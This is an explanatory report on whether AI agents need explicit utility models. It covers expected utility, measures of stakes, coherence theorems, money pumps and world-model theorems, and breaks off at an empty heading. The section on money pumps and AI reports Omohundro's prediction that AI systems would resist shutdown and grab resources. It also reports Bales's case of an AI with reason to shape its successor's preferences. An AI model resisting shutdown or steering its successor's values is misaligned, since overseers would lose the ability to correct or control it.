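# Whether artificial agents need an explicit model of expected utility and stakes to choose sensibly

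## Expected utility, stakes and what counts as an explicit model

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. Its standard advice is to score every possible outcome of each option, weight each score by the outcome's probability, and take the option with the highest total. The advice applies to any agent, meaning anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. Yet many agents choose well without any calculation that an observer could identify, as when a commuter takes the usual train out of habit. Researchers in artificial intelligence have disagreed for decades about what this implies for machines. Some want the calculation and its scores written into the agent, while others expect training to produce them or think an agent can do without them.

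### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot can reach its customer by two routes. The safe route is worth 8 whatever the weather. The short route goes through an underpass and is worth 10 if the underpass is dry but −40 if it has flooded.

| | Dry (probability 0.9) | Flooded (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Short route | 10 | −40 | 5 |

The scores are utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, so it need not track money or anything that a bystander would care about. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the expected utility of an act A as

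EU(A) = U(O₁) × Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ) × Cr(Sₙ),

where S₁ to Sₙ are the states that the world may be in, Cr is the agent's confidence in each state, and O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes of A in those states. For the short route the sum is 10 × 0.9 + (−40) × 0.1 = 9 − 4 = 5. The safe route comes to 8, so the robot should take it. The difference between the best option and the next best, here 3, is the expected-utility gap.

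The stakes are the largest difference in utility between the best and worst options in any one possible state of the world. If the underpass is dry, the routes differ by 2. If it has flooded, they differ by 8 − (−40) = 48. The stakes are therefore 48, sixteen times the gap.

One reason to weight outcomes by probability is that doing so gives better average results over many choices. A robot that considered only the most likely outcome would take the short route every day. Over a thousand deliveries with independent weather, it would average close to 5 per trip, while a robot that always took the safe route would average 8. Other arguments for the rule rely on theorems about what consistent choice requires.

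### When the size of the numbers matters

Multiplying every utility in the table by 100 makes the routes worth 800 and 500, the gap 300 and the stakes 4,800, but the robot should still take the safe route. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) states the general result, which goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, that an agent's preferences fix its utility function only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. Stakes of 48 are therefore meaningful only in comparison with another quantity on the same scale, such as the utility lost by inspecting the underpass before setting out.

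An agent that only has to pick the best option, and can deliberate without using time or resources, needs only the order of the expected utilities. That order depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are, not just on how they rank. If a flood had a utility of −5 for the robot instead of −40, early delivery would still be the best outcome and a flood the worst, but the short route would now have the highest expected utility, at 8.5. Somebody therefore has to get the relative sizes of the utilities roughly right, though the designer can do this once, on paper, without the robot ever handling a number.

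Some choice rules do respond to the absolute size of utilities. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) gives its agents a tie-break: when the two best actions differ by less than 0.1, the agent picks between them at random, using the softmax formula, which slightly favours the higher value. A gap of 3 is too large for the tie-break to apply. Dividing all the robot's utilities by 100 changes neither its preferences nor the weather, but it shrinks the gap to 0.03, and the rule then sends the robot through the underpass about 49 times in 100.

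### What "stakes" can mean

No formal definition of stakes is generally accepted. Most of the work on the notion comes from a dispute in epistemology over whether it is harder to *know* something when more depends on it. In the standard case, a man is confident that his bank opens on Saturday. People tend to grant that he knows this when little depends on it, but hesitate when an important cheque will bounce if he is wrong. Even within that dispute, Anderson and Hawthorne (2019), in *Knowledge, practical adequacy and stakes*, call the notion "somewhat inchoate", and Baumann (2024), in *What's a(t) stake?*, finds it remarkable that it has been discussed so little in detail.

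Baumann's own measure applies to a proposition, such as "the underpass is dry". It multiplies the probability that the proposition is false by the difference between how acting on it turns out if it is true and if it is false. Baumann calls the result knowledge-stakes and distinguishes it from action-stakes, which depend on how far apart the available acts are in the agent's ranking and so are close to the expected-utility gap. Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, asks instead how confident one must be in a proposition before it is rational to act on it, and derives a ratio of the loss from being wrong to the gain from being right. For the robot the ratio is 24, so it would need odds of 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96, before the short route became as good as the safe one, but it has only 0.9. Anderson and Hawthorne consider a measure closer to the working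 definition. According to Baumann, it is the largest possible loss from acting on the proposition, compared with not acting on it, minus the largest possible loss from acting on its negation.

| Measure | For the robot | With all utilities × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Working definition of stakes | 8 − (−40) = 48 | 4,800 |
| Expected-utility gap | 8 − 5 = 3 | 300 |
| Knowledge-stakes (Baumann) | (10 − (−40)) × 0.1 = 5 | 500 |
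| Difference in maximum regret (Anderson and Hawthorne) | 48 − 2 = 46 | 4,600 |
| Stakes ratio (Russell) | 48 ÷ 2 = 24 | 24 |

Russell's ratio is the only one of these measures that stays the same when the sums grow, which Russell concedes is awkward. If one person chooses between two boxes, one of which holds £1, and another chooses between two boxes, one of which holds £1,000, the ratio is 1 in both cases, though most people would say that the second person has more at stake. The ratio is better described as measuring long odds. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, distinguishes long odds from high stakes and holds that long odds are what make people lose knowledge.

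The stakes can also be high when the gap is zero. In one of Baumann's cases, a traveller reaches a fork where one road leads to heaven and the other to hell, and each road is equally likely to be the one to heaven. The two roads have equal expected utility, but the stakes are as high as they can be on the working definition. Although the traveller has no reason to prefer either road, there is strong reason to find out more before setting off.

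The working definition also has a drawback, because it ignores probability. The robot's stakes are 48 whether the chance of a flood is one in ten or one in a million, whereas Baumann's measure would fall from 5 to 0.00005. The working definition may be closer to ordinary usage, since Baumann cites a finding by Pinillos and Simpson that changing the probabilities does not change how high people judge the stakes to be. But anyone who uses it has to account for the probabilities separately before deciding what to do, or remote catastrophes would dominate every choice.

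Unlike stakes, risk concerns how widely the outcomes of a single option spread. Suppose two envelopes hold the same unknown sum, either $1 or $1,000. Taking either one is a gamble, but the agent gets the same sum whichever it takes, so the stakes are zero. Economists usually build an agent's dislike of risk into the utilities themselves. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent gives £0, £100 and £1,000 utilities of 0, 1 and 4, and so prefers a sure £100 to a one-in-five chance of £1,000, because 0.2 × 4 is only 0.8. The book calls this treatment odd, since a person might value every extra pound equally and still avoid gambles.

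The stakes also don't show whether a loss is permanent. The same book imagines an investor who puts everything into a startup with a 20% chance of paying back tenfold. The expected return is 200%, but an investor who goes all in ten times in a row is almost certain to go bankrupt, because one failure leaves nothing to invest. The robot's −40 could stand for a soaked parcel or for a robot destroyed by water. If the utilities cover only today's delivery, they understate the loss of the robot, and the designer has to add the value of all the deliveries it would have made.

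### Policies, world models and regret

A policy is the rule, explicit or learned, that determines an agent's action in each situation. For example, "always go the safe way" is a policy. A world model is information that can be used to predict the consequences of actions. It may be wrong. Levine imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map marks a highway as the delivery address. Regret is how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible. When the short route has a 0.1 chance of flooding, a robot that always goes the safe way has a regret of zero. If the city improves its drains and the chance drops to 0.02, the short route becomes worth 9, and the same policy has a regret of 1 per trip.

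### Four claims about what is inside an agent

People who say that an agent "has a utility function" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest sense is fitted utility, the numbers that an observer assigns to outcomes so that the agent's choices look like expected-utility maximisation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses this sense, counting an agent as an expected-utility maximiser if *some* utility function exists by which its strategies always do at least as well as the alternatives. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) assumes that an observer can realistically see only an agent's choices, and uses a theorem of Savage's to represent them by beliefs and utilities. A robot whose entire program is "turn left" meets this standard at its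 fork. The numbers in the table fit its behaviour, but so do numbers on which the underpass never floods and the robot's utility for tunnels is low. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a world model.

Decodable value is an estimate of value that can be read from a network's internal activity, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small model trained to read it. Suppose a probe on the robot's network returns 5 for the short route on an ordinary day and 9 when the forecast is good. That could happen just because the network takes in the forecast and the route's value follows from it. A robot that turns left whatever the forecast might carry the same signal. In *Mental Explicitness*, Steiner gives a similar warning about human minds, where the visual system processes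 a great deal that the person never explicitly knows. Steiner is concerned with what a person can know, not what drives behaviour, but in both cases finding information in a system doesn't show what the system does with it.

Showing that a robot uses a value to choose requires changing that value and observing what the robot does. If a researcher raises the internal estimate for the short route from 5 to 9, past the safe route's 8, and the robot turns towards the underpass, the robot is using the estimate to choose. This result would not show that a designer put the estimate there or that the robot represents the stakes. An expected utility of 5 may summarise a nine-in-ten chance of 10 and a one-in-ten chance of −40, or a certain 5. A robot that stores only the totals 8 and 5 can calculate the difference between them, but it can't recover the difference of 48 between the safe route's 8 and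 the short route's worst outcome of −40.

A built-in utility model is a separate component that the designers add to score outcomes, and the agent consults it when choosing. In this example, the robot would store the values 8, 10 and −40 and run a routine that weights them by the forecast. The robot could still lack a fitted utility. If the routine stops at random whenever the battery runs low, the robot's choices may contradict one another from day to day, and no single utility function will fit them.

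### Build it in, train it, or leave it out

Decision-theoretic AI builds the expected-utility calculation into the agent. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025), a review, describes the standard design, a "utility-based agent" that tracks its environment and chooses whatever maximises its expected utility. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) makes this ability part of the definition of agency: an agent must create a world model, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of its actions, and reliably perform the one with the highest expected utility. The robot that always turns left is not an agent by that standard. The definition does not require the ability to come from a designer, however. Building the calculation in lets an operator inspect the numbers, argue about them and change one without touching the rest. Its drawback, which Levine calls serious, is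 that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation, with exact updating of beliefs and a search over a space of possible futures that grows exponentially.

Others expect agents to learn whatever they need in training. Levine observes that today's AI agents learn their world models rather than having engineers build them. Richens, Everitt and Abel have proved that if an agent copes with a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can extract an accurate predictive model from its policy alone. Their work supports the view that agents acquire a model in becoming competent, though Levine cautions, about a companion theorem, that extracting a model from an agent's behaviour doesn't show how the agent represents it, or whether it does. It is less certain that training also gives agents the intended utilities. Reinforcement learning, the main method for training agents, scores their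 actions with a numerical reward, but a robot trained on rewards of 8, 10 and −40 may not come to value those outcomes in those proportions. It might instead learn to avoid tunnels, and keep avoiding them after the drains are repaired.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the main advocate of leaving representation out. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, reported a series of mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. He built them from activity producers that worked in parallel, each connected directly to the world through its own perception and action, with no central model to receive sensor information and issue plans. Jordanous (2020) traces the approach to his belief that artificial intelligence should take its guidance from the way human intelligence evolved. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, sympathetically sets out the engineering argument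 for the approach before attacking it. The argument is that reasoning ahead of time is slow and fragile, and that a creature that knows where to look can use the world as its memory. Kirsh describes an insect that feeds on sugar and flees predators. One module makes it wander, another makes it feed, and a third overrides the others and stops it when something looms. The insect seems to weigh several goals, but it predicts nothing, and its preferences are built into the wiring that determines which module overrides the others.

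A delivery robot on these lines might carry a water sensor that reverses its wheels. That would save it from a puddle, but possibly not from a flood around the next bend, so the designer would also have to wire in the left turn. A person would still have made the trade-off between a slightly late parcel and a ruined one before the robot was switched on.

Kirsh accepts that a surprising amount of intelligent activity can work this way, but he argues that the approach reaches a limit because some kinds of perception, learning and control either require concepts or become much simpler with them. He also doubts that Brooks's machines are as free of representation as claimed, since their wires carry signals that vary with edges and obstacles in the room, which already counts as representation on a generous definition. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, shares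 this doubt and concludes that Brooks really gave up central control rather than representation.

A robot of any of these designs can deliver equally well at a fork where conditions never change. If the drains improve, the robot with a built-in model needs only a new flood probability to switch routes. The wired robot keeps making the detour, at a regret of 1 per trip, until somebody rewires it. The trained robot's response depends on what it learned in training.

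## Theorems about consistent choice

This report hasn't yet explained where the delivery robot's utilities of 8, 10 and −40 come from. In the early twentieth century, some economists, including Vilfredo Pareto, argued that such numbers can only be based on choices, and that choices show only the order of someone's preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. If neither set is better, expected utility can't guide anyone, because switching sets can change which gamble has the highest expected utility.

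In 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how to infer a person's utilities from their choices under uncertainty. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Theorems of this kind later became the basis of a well-known argument that capable AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximisers, whatever their design.

### From gambles to numbers

Von Neumann's construction assigns a utility of 0 to the worst outcome, a flood, and 1 to the best, a quick trip through a dry underpass. To place the safe delivery on this scale, an experimenter offers the robot a choice between the safe delivery for certain and a gamble that yields the quick trip with probability p and the flood otherwise. The robot takes the gamble when p is close to 1, refuses it when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value in between. At that value, the gamble's expected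 utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the safe delivery must also have a utility of p.

For this robot, the short route becomes as good as the safe one when p, the probability of a dry underpass, reaches 0.96. Multiplying the new utilities by 50 and subtracting 40 turns 0, 0.96 and 1 back into −40, 8 and 10. The two scales differ in their unit and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and the robot's choices fit both equally well. Once somebody has fixed the two end points, the choices determine every other number. Russell's ratio of 24 is the same on both scales.

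Because the scale can be chosen freely, we also can't compare two robots' utilities to tell which has more at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that utilities of this kind can't be compared between agents. One agent may find every option mediocre while another with the same preferences finds some wonderful and others unbearable.

The construction works only if the agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, the axioms:

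- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, it will give up B for a gamble on A against C when the risk of C is small enough, and keep B when the risk is large enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

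Many presentations include a further condition, that only a gamble's final probabilities matter, not how many stages it has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if the agent ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its unit and zero point.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would accept no risk of them at all. Suppose the robot always refused the gamble, however small the chance of a flood. Then no p below 1 would make it indifferent between the gamble and the safe delivery. Setting p at 1 wouldn't either, because the gamble would then be a certain quick trip, which the robot prefers to the safe delivery. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that the many people who think they would never risk death for $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 note.

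The economist Maurice Allais gave a well-known counterexample to independence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 because lottery 2 is certain, but prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4. With the utility of $0 set at 0, the first preference requires 0.34 × U($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × U($2,500). The second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities for these sums can satisfy both. One way to save the theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that winning nothing is more frustrating when a prize was almost certain, so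 the two outcomes of $0 may have different utilities. This is reasonable here, but the same freedom to redescribe outcomes causes problems later.

### Fitting beliefs as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have known probabilities, but the robot has only a forecast, which it may trust to varying degrees. In a 1954 book, Leonard Savage removed the need for known probabilities by deriving the agent's beliefs, as well as its utilities, from its preferences.

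The idea is that an agent shows which of two events it thinks more likely when it chooses which one to stake a prize on. If the agent's utilities are already known, Ramsey's earlier method can express its confidence as a number. Suppose the robot is indifferent between the short route and a guaranteed late delivery with a utility of 5. If c is its confidence that the underpass is dry, then 5 = 10c − 40(1 − c), so c is 0.9.

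Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits them, along with a utility function that is again unique except for the choice of unit and zero. This is consistent with the earlier point that many pairings of a goal with a world model fit the same behaviour, because Savage assumes much more than a record of behaviour. His agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including some acts that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, nobody could perform, such as a stroll that leaves the walker miserably wet even if no rain falls. He also assumes that an outcome is equally desirable in every state. An observer who has only watched the robot turn left at one fork has neither that full ranking nor grounds for that assumption.

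Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* distinguishes requirements of coherence, such as transitivity, from requirements of structure, such as a complete ranking of infinitely many prospects. Any agent that maximises expected utility must satisfy the coherence requirements. The structural requirements are included to make the proof work, and an agent could lack that structure and still have preferences whose strength a utility function measures.

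### A money pump

The theorems show only what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. The usual argument for satisfying them is that an agent that breaks one can end up with a sure loss. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes an agent that prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. It will pay a penny each time to swap what it has for the item it prefers.

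| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Banana | 1p |
| 2 | Banana | Carrot | 2p |
| 3 | Carrot | Apple | 3p |

After three trades the agent has its apple back and is 3p poorer. If it started with £3, a trader could repeat the cycle a hundred times and leave it with an apple and no money.

This works only if the agent is short-sighted. If it knows which offers are coming, it can reason backwards from the last one. It would accept the third trade, so making the second trade means ending up with an apple. It prefers the banana to that, so it stops after the first trade. It has paid a penny for something it likes better than what it had, which is not a loss by its own preferences.

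*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repairs the argument with a different sequence of offers. The agent holds a carrot and can pay a penny to keep it and end the trading. If it doesn't pay, someone will offer to swap the carrot for a banana and, if it declines, for an apple. The agent knows it would accept the apple at the last stage, and it prefers the banana to the apple, so it would take the banana. But it would rather pay a penny and keep the carrot than end up with the banana, so it pays at the outset. It could have kept the carrot for nothing by turning down both offers. Decision theorists call its strategy dominated, because another available strategy does better whatever happens.

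### From money pumps to artificial intelligence

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, applied this line of thought to machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture drawn from von Neumann's work in economics. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he added that they will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. He warned that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

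In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives an example of an agent who loses out through inconsistent trades without anyone trying to exploit her. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, the second only if it is worth at most 2, and the third only if it is worth at most 3. Yudkowsky argues that if no consistent rate of exchange fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement of them would have left the agent with more.

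He accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but he expects people to be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a much more powerful system. The system would therefore look to them as if it had consistent preferences. This claim about what observers could detect is more modest than Omohundro's claim about how the system represents its goals.

Bales breaks the argument into three premises. The first is that an agent that violates any of the axioms is open to a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The second is that advanced AI systems will not be open to such trades. The third is that knowing a system behaves as if it maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. He rejects all three but thinks a weaker version of each may survive.

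The first premise fails for continuity. Nobody has found a money pump against an agent that violates continuity. In the nearest equivalent, an agent that will accept no risk of some disaster will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of it, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. This may be strange, but the agent isn't certain to end up worse off, because each penny removes some risk. Bales gives the example of a system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and sees no reason why it couldn't be capable. Such an AI would have no ordinary utility function, because no finite number could represent the stakes as it sees them.

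Bales challenges the second premise with the example of company boards. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Under majority voting, the board's preferences go in a circle, even though each member's may be consistent. Many boards vote this way even though their companies face fierce competition. Bales admits that this is far from decisive. The example supports the claim that agents with inconsistent preferences can survive competition when nobody is in a position to exploit them.

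That condition matters for AI systems as well. To money-pump one, somebody would have to know its preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods it wants. Such a person might find it easier to lie to the system or take advantage of knowing more than it does about the stock market, and consistent preferences would not prevent either. Removing inconsistencies also takes development time that could be spent improving the system's knowledge of finance, and perfect consistency requires additional computation.

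Bales also considers an AI that helps to train its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor would have to lack at least one of these preferences. If it preferred A to C instead, it would spend resources on replacing C with A, which its predecessor would regard as a change for the worse. An inconsistent system therefore has some reason not to make its successor consistent.

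These objections are compatible with a weaker claim. Development favours competent systems, so inconsistencies that hurt performance in everyday operation are likely to disappear. Bales accepts that AI systems may be pushed to approximate expected-utility maximisation, especially in the situations that they meet most often and where exploitation is a serious risk, but he doesn't think this pressure must move them very far towards it.

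### Agents that leave some comparisons open

Completeness is the axiom that agents can most plausibly violate without harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and a banana, adding a penny to the apple should make it prefer the apple, but if it cannot compare the two, the penny may make no difference.

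This seems to leave the agent open to a money pump. Suppose it has an apple and a penny. It has no preference between these and a banana, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between the banana and an apple alone, so it may then swap the banana for an apple and end up where it started, minus the penny.

The agent can avoid this loss by refusing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the apple with the penny, it refuses the apple alone and keeps the banana. It doesn't consider the banana worse than the apple and penny, so by its own preferences it has lost nothing. The agent only needs to remember what it has turned down, and its preferences can remain incomplete.

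Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the common claim that any system must either act like an expected-utility maximiser or waste resources. According to Bales, Thornley holds that no exploitability argument for completeness works for advanced AI. Defenders of completeness have several replies. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, agents with incomplete preferences can still be led to dominated strategies. This is true of the fruit agent without its rule, since its preferences permit both swaps. But they don't require them, and an agent that cares about the penny can adopt the rule.

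A second reply is that an agent's preferences are automatically complete if "preferring" an option just means being disposed to choose it, since the agent must do something when it faces a choice. Many economists use the word this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that *explains* choices, and an agent may not have made one. Many of them don't consider completeness a requirement of rationality, and commonly ask only that the agent *could* fill the gaps in its preferences without contradicting itself.

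A third reply, which is harder to answer, comes from the rule itself. Suppose the agent trades an apple and a penny for a banana on Monday. On Tuesday it receives another banana and penny, and trades those for an apple. Each trade is harmless by itself, but together they leave the agent with the same fruit and two fewer pennies than if it had made neither. The rule prevents this only if it covers everything the agent has ever turned down. The agent then has to behave on Tuesday as if it had preferred bananas all along. Over a long life, an agent that follows the rule strictly may come to look much like one whose preferences were complete from the start.

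Even so, the agent's first choice settled which preference it appears to have, and that choice could have gone either way. An observer would find a utility function that fits the agent's record afterwards, but couldn't have worked it out beforehand from the agent's preferences, because they left that choice open. This difference helps to explain why Bales and Thornley disagree. Bales wants to model how advanced AI will behave, and he suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose, while Thornley is asking whether such systems will actually decide by maximising expected utility.

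### Utility functions that fit anything

Bales's third objection affects the whole argument, because an observer who can choose the utilities freely can make any behaviour look like expected-utility maximisation. This includes the behaviour of the agent that paid 3p to get its apple back, which seemed to be a clear counterexample. Suppose the agent prefers a banana at noon to an apple at noon, a carrot at one o'clock to a banana at one o'clock, and an apple at two to a carrot at two. If each improvement is worth a penny to it, its trades are consistent.

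Choices that look inconsistent are sometimes consistent once the outcomes are described more fully. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly out and back. The customer wanted the trip, so ending up at home with less money doesn't show that they were confused. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, citing the AI researcher Rohin Shah, that an agent could have a utility function that ranks whatever it actually did above every other possible history. With such a function, even a robot that only twitches would be maximising utility.

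An observer can make any behaviour fit expected-utility theory even more easily by giving every outcome the same utility. All options then have the same expected utility, so any choice maximises it, including one that a robot makes by flipping a coin at the fork. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow an agent that is indifferent to everything, whereas Savage's exclude one by requiring at least one strict preference.

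The stakes fitted to an agent's choices vary as freely as the fitted utilities. For example, three sets of utilities fit the choices of a delivery robot that always turns left, towards the safe route.

| Utilities that the observer assigns | Expected-utility gap | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10 and −40, with a flood probability of 0.1 | 3 | 48 |
| 1 for turning left, 0 for turning right | 1 | 1 |
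| 5 for every outcome | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling can't turn one of these rows into another, because the stakes are sixteen times the gap in the first row and equal to it in the second. So we can't tell from the robot's left turns whether it has anything at stake in the weather.

The remedy is to restrict what the utilities may depend on. If they may depend only on the agent's final fruit and money, the three-penny circle does contradict expected-utility maximisation. Yudkowsky builds such restrictions into his examples, since he assumes that Alice wants more fruit. Bales agrees that restrictions can make the theory informative, provided they also cover the probabilities. But they have to come from outside the theory, such as from studying how present AI systems develop or from an argument that capable agents tend to have simple goals. He suggests that once people know that much about a system's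 goals, they may learn more from that knowledge than from the expected-utility model.

### Different machinery, same choices

Even with suitable restrictions, a utility function fitted to an agent's choices describes only what the agent chooses. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a way to assess the results of a decision procedure, not as the procedure itself, so a rational agent need not have the concept of expected utility. Bales likewise separates the claim that an AI will calculate expected utilities from the claim that it will act as if it did, and argues about the second because that is enough to predict the AI's behavior.

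Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. Robert funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects everything that costs more than $600,000, and no proposal falls in between. His decisions fit a price of $510,000 per life just as well as one of $590,000. Yet he may find it taboo to put a price on life and never think of a number. He may just move money around in the budget until he can't see how to save more lives.

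The choice theorems are therefore not enough to support Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will come to *represent* their goals as utility functions. An argument that explicit goals are easier for a system to check or preserve when it rewrites itself might supply the missing support. Some later theorems do derive an agent's internal structure from how well it performs, but they start from different assumptions.

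A robot's choices need not reveal whether it calculates expected utility. Suppose one delivery robot stores the utilities 8, 10 and −40 and calculates the expected utility of both routes each morning. Another only follows a rule to go left if the chance of a flood is above 0.04 and right if it is below. They choose the same route on every forecast, so any utility function that fits one fits the other. If the company starts carrying more valuable parcels and the utility of a flood falls to −90, the first robot needs only that number changed, but somebody has to work out a new threshold of 0.02 for the second.

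## Theorems about what a competent agent must have learned

Savage's theorem attributes beliefs to any agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms, but those beliefs needn't be true. A robot could rank its options consistently while believing that a flooded underpass is dry. Other theorems assume that the agent performs well, rather than that its preferences are consistent. A robot that does well at many different tasks in a city seems to need to have learned something true about the city, and these theorems make that idea precise.

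### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, such as a thermostat controlling a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby proved something weaker than the title suggests. Their proof does not show that a good regulator must contain a description of how the system works.

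Conant and Ashby measured good regulation by entropy, roughly how unpredictable the outcome is. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, their theorem shows that a regulator that minimises entropy must be deterministic, meaning it always responds to the same situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpret this fixed set of responses as the model. For example, if a thermostat turns the heating on in cold weather and off in warm weather, its two settings correspond to two kinds of weather.

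But the theorem doesn't require the responses to differ. In a deep cellar that stays at 12°C all year, a heater that is permanently off regulates the temperature perfectly, and its one setting contains no information about the weather. Richens and colleagues therefore don't accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. Nayebi (2026) adds in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that constant policies can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires several coordinated steps. The newer theorems start from such tasks.

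### An agent that takes instructions

Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term "world model" for anything from a video generator to a simulator. Richens and colleagues use it for an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. For example, pressing the button at a crossing might have a 0.3 chance of turning the light green.

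Their agent is goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the crossing, pressing the button and getting a green light. It can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or alert an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

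The theorem also covers imperfect agents. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. For example, if the best possible agent would achieve some goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem assumes that this bound holds for every goal up to a certain depth, but makes no assumptions about the agent's training, its architecture or the consistency of its preferences. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent must see which state it is in, have at least two actions and not choose at random.

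### Ten presses of a button

Suppose an observer wants to use the robot's choices to infer the probability that pressing the button at the crossing turns the light green. The true probability is 0.3. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. The robot can turn left first and then get at most k green lights from ten presses, or turn right first and then get more than k.

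After its first turn, the robot has to return to the crossing ten times and press the button each time. It has unlimited time and can always find its way back, so the journeys don't affect its chance of success. It also can't influence the light. Its first turn is therefore a bet on how many times the light will be green.

| k | Chance of at most k greens | Chance of more than k greens | Better first turn |
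|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

As the observer raises k, a perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 3. This is the median number of greens, which is always within 1 of the average (here 10 × 0.3 = 3). Dividing the switching point by the number of presses gives an estimate of 0.3. Richens and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts a half from the switching point before dividing, which gives 0.25. With a thousand presses, subtracting a half would lower the estimate by only 0.0005.

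An imperfect agent may switch at a different point, but not one far from the optimal point. With a failure rate of 0.2, the robot still has to switch at 3. Turning left at k = 2 would give it a 0.38 chance of success, which is less than 80% of the 0.62 it would get by turning right. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may turn left at k = 2 or right at k = 3, but it must still turn right at k = 1 and left at k = 4. The switch then comes at 2, 3 or 4, and dividing by ten gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

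Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the full set of transition probabilities. The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal, and doesn't have to look inside the agent or watch it carry out the task.

### How accurate the model has to be

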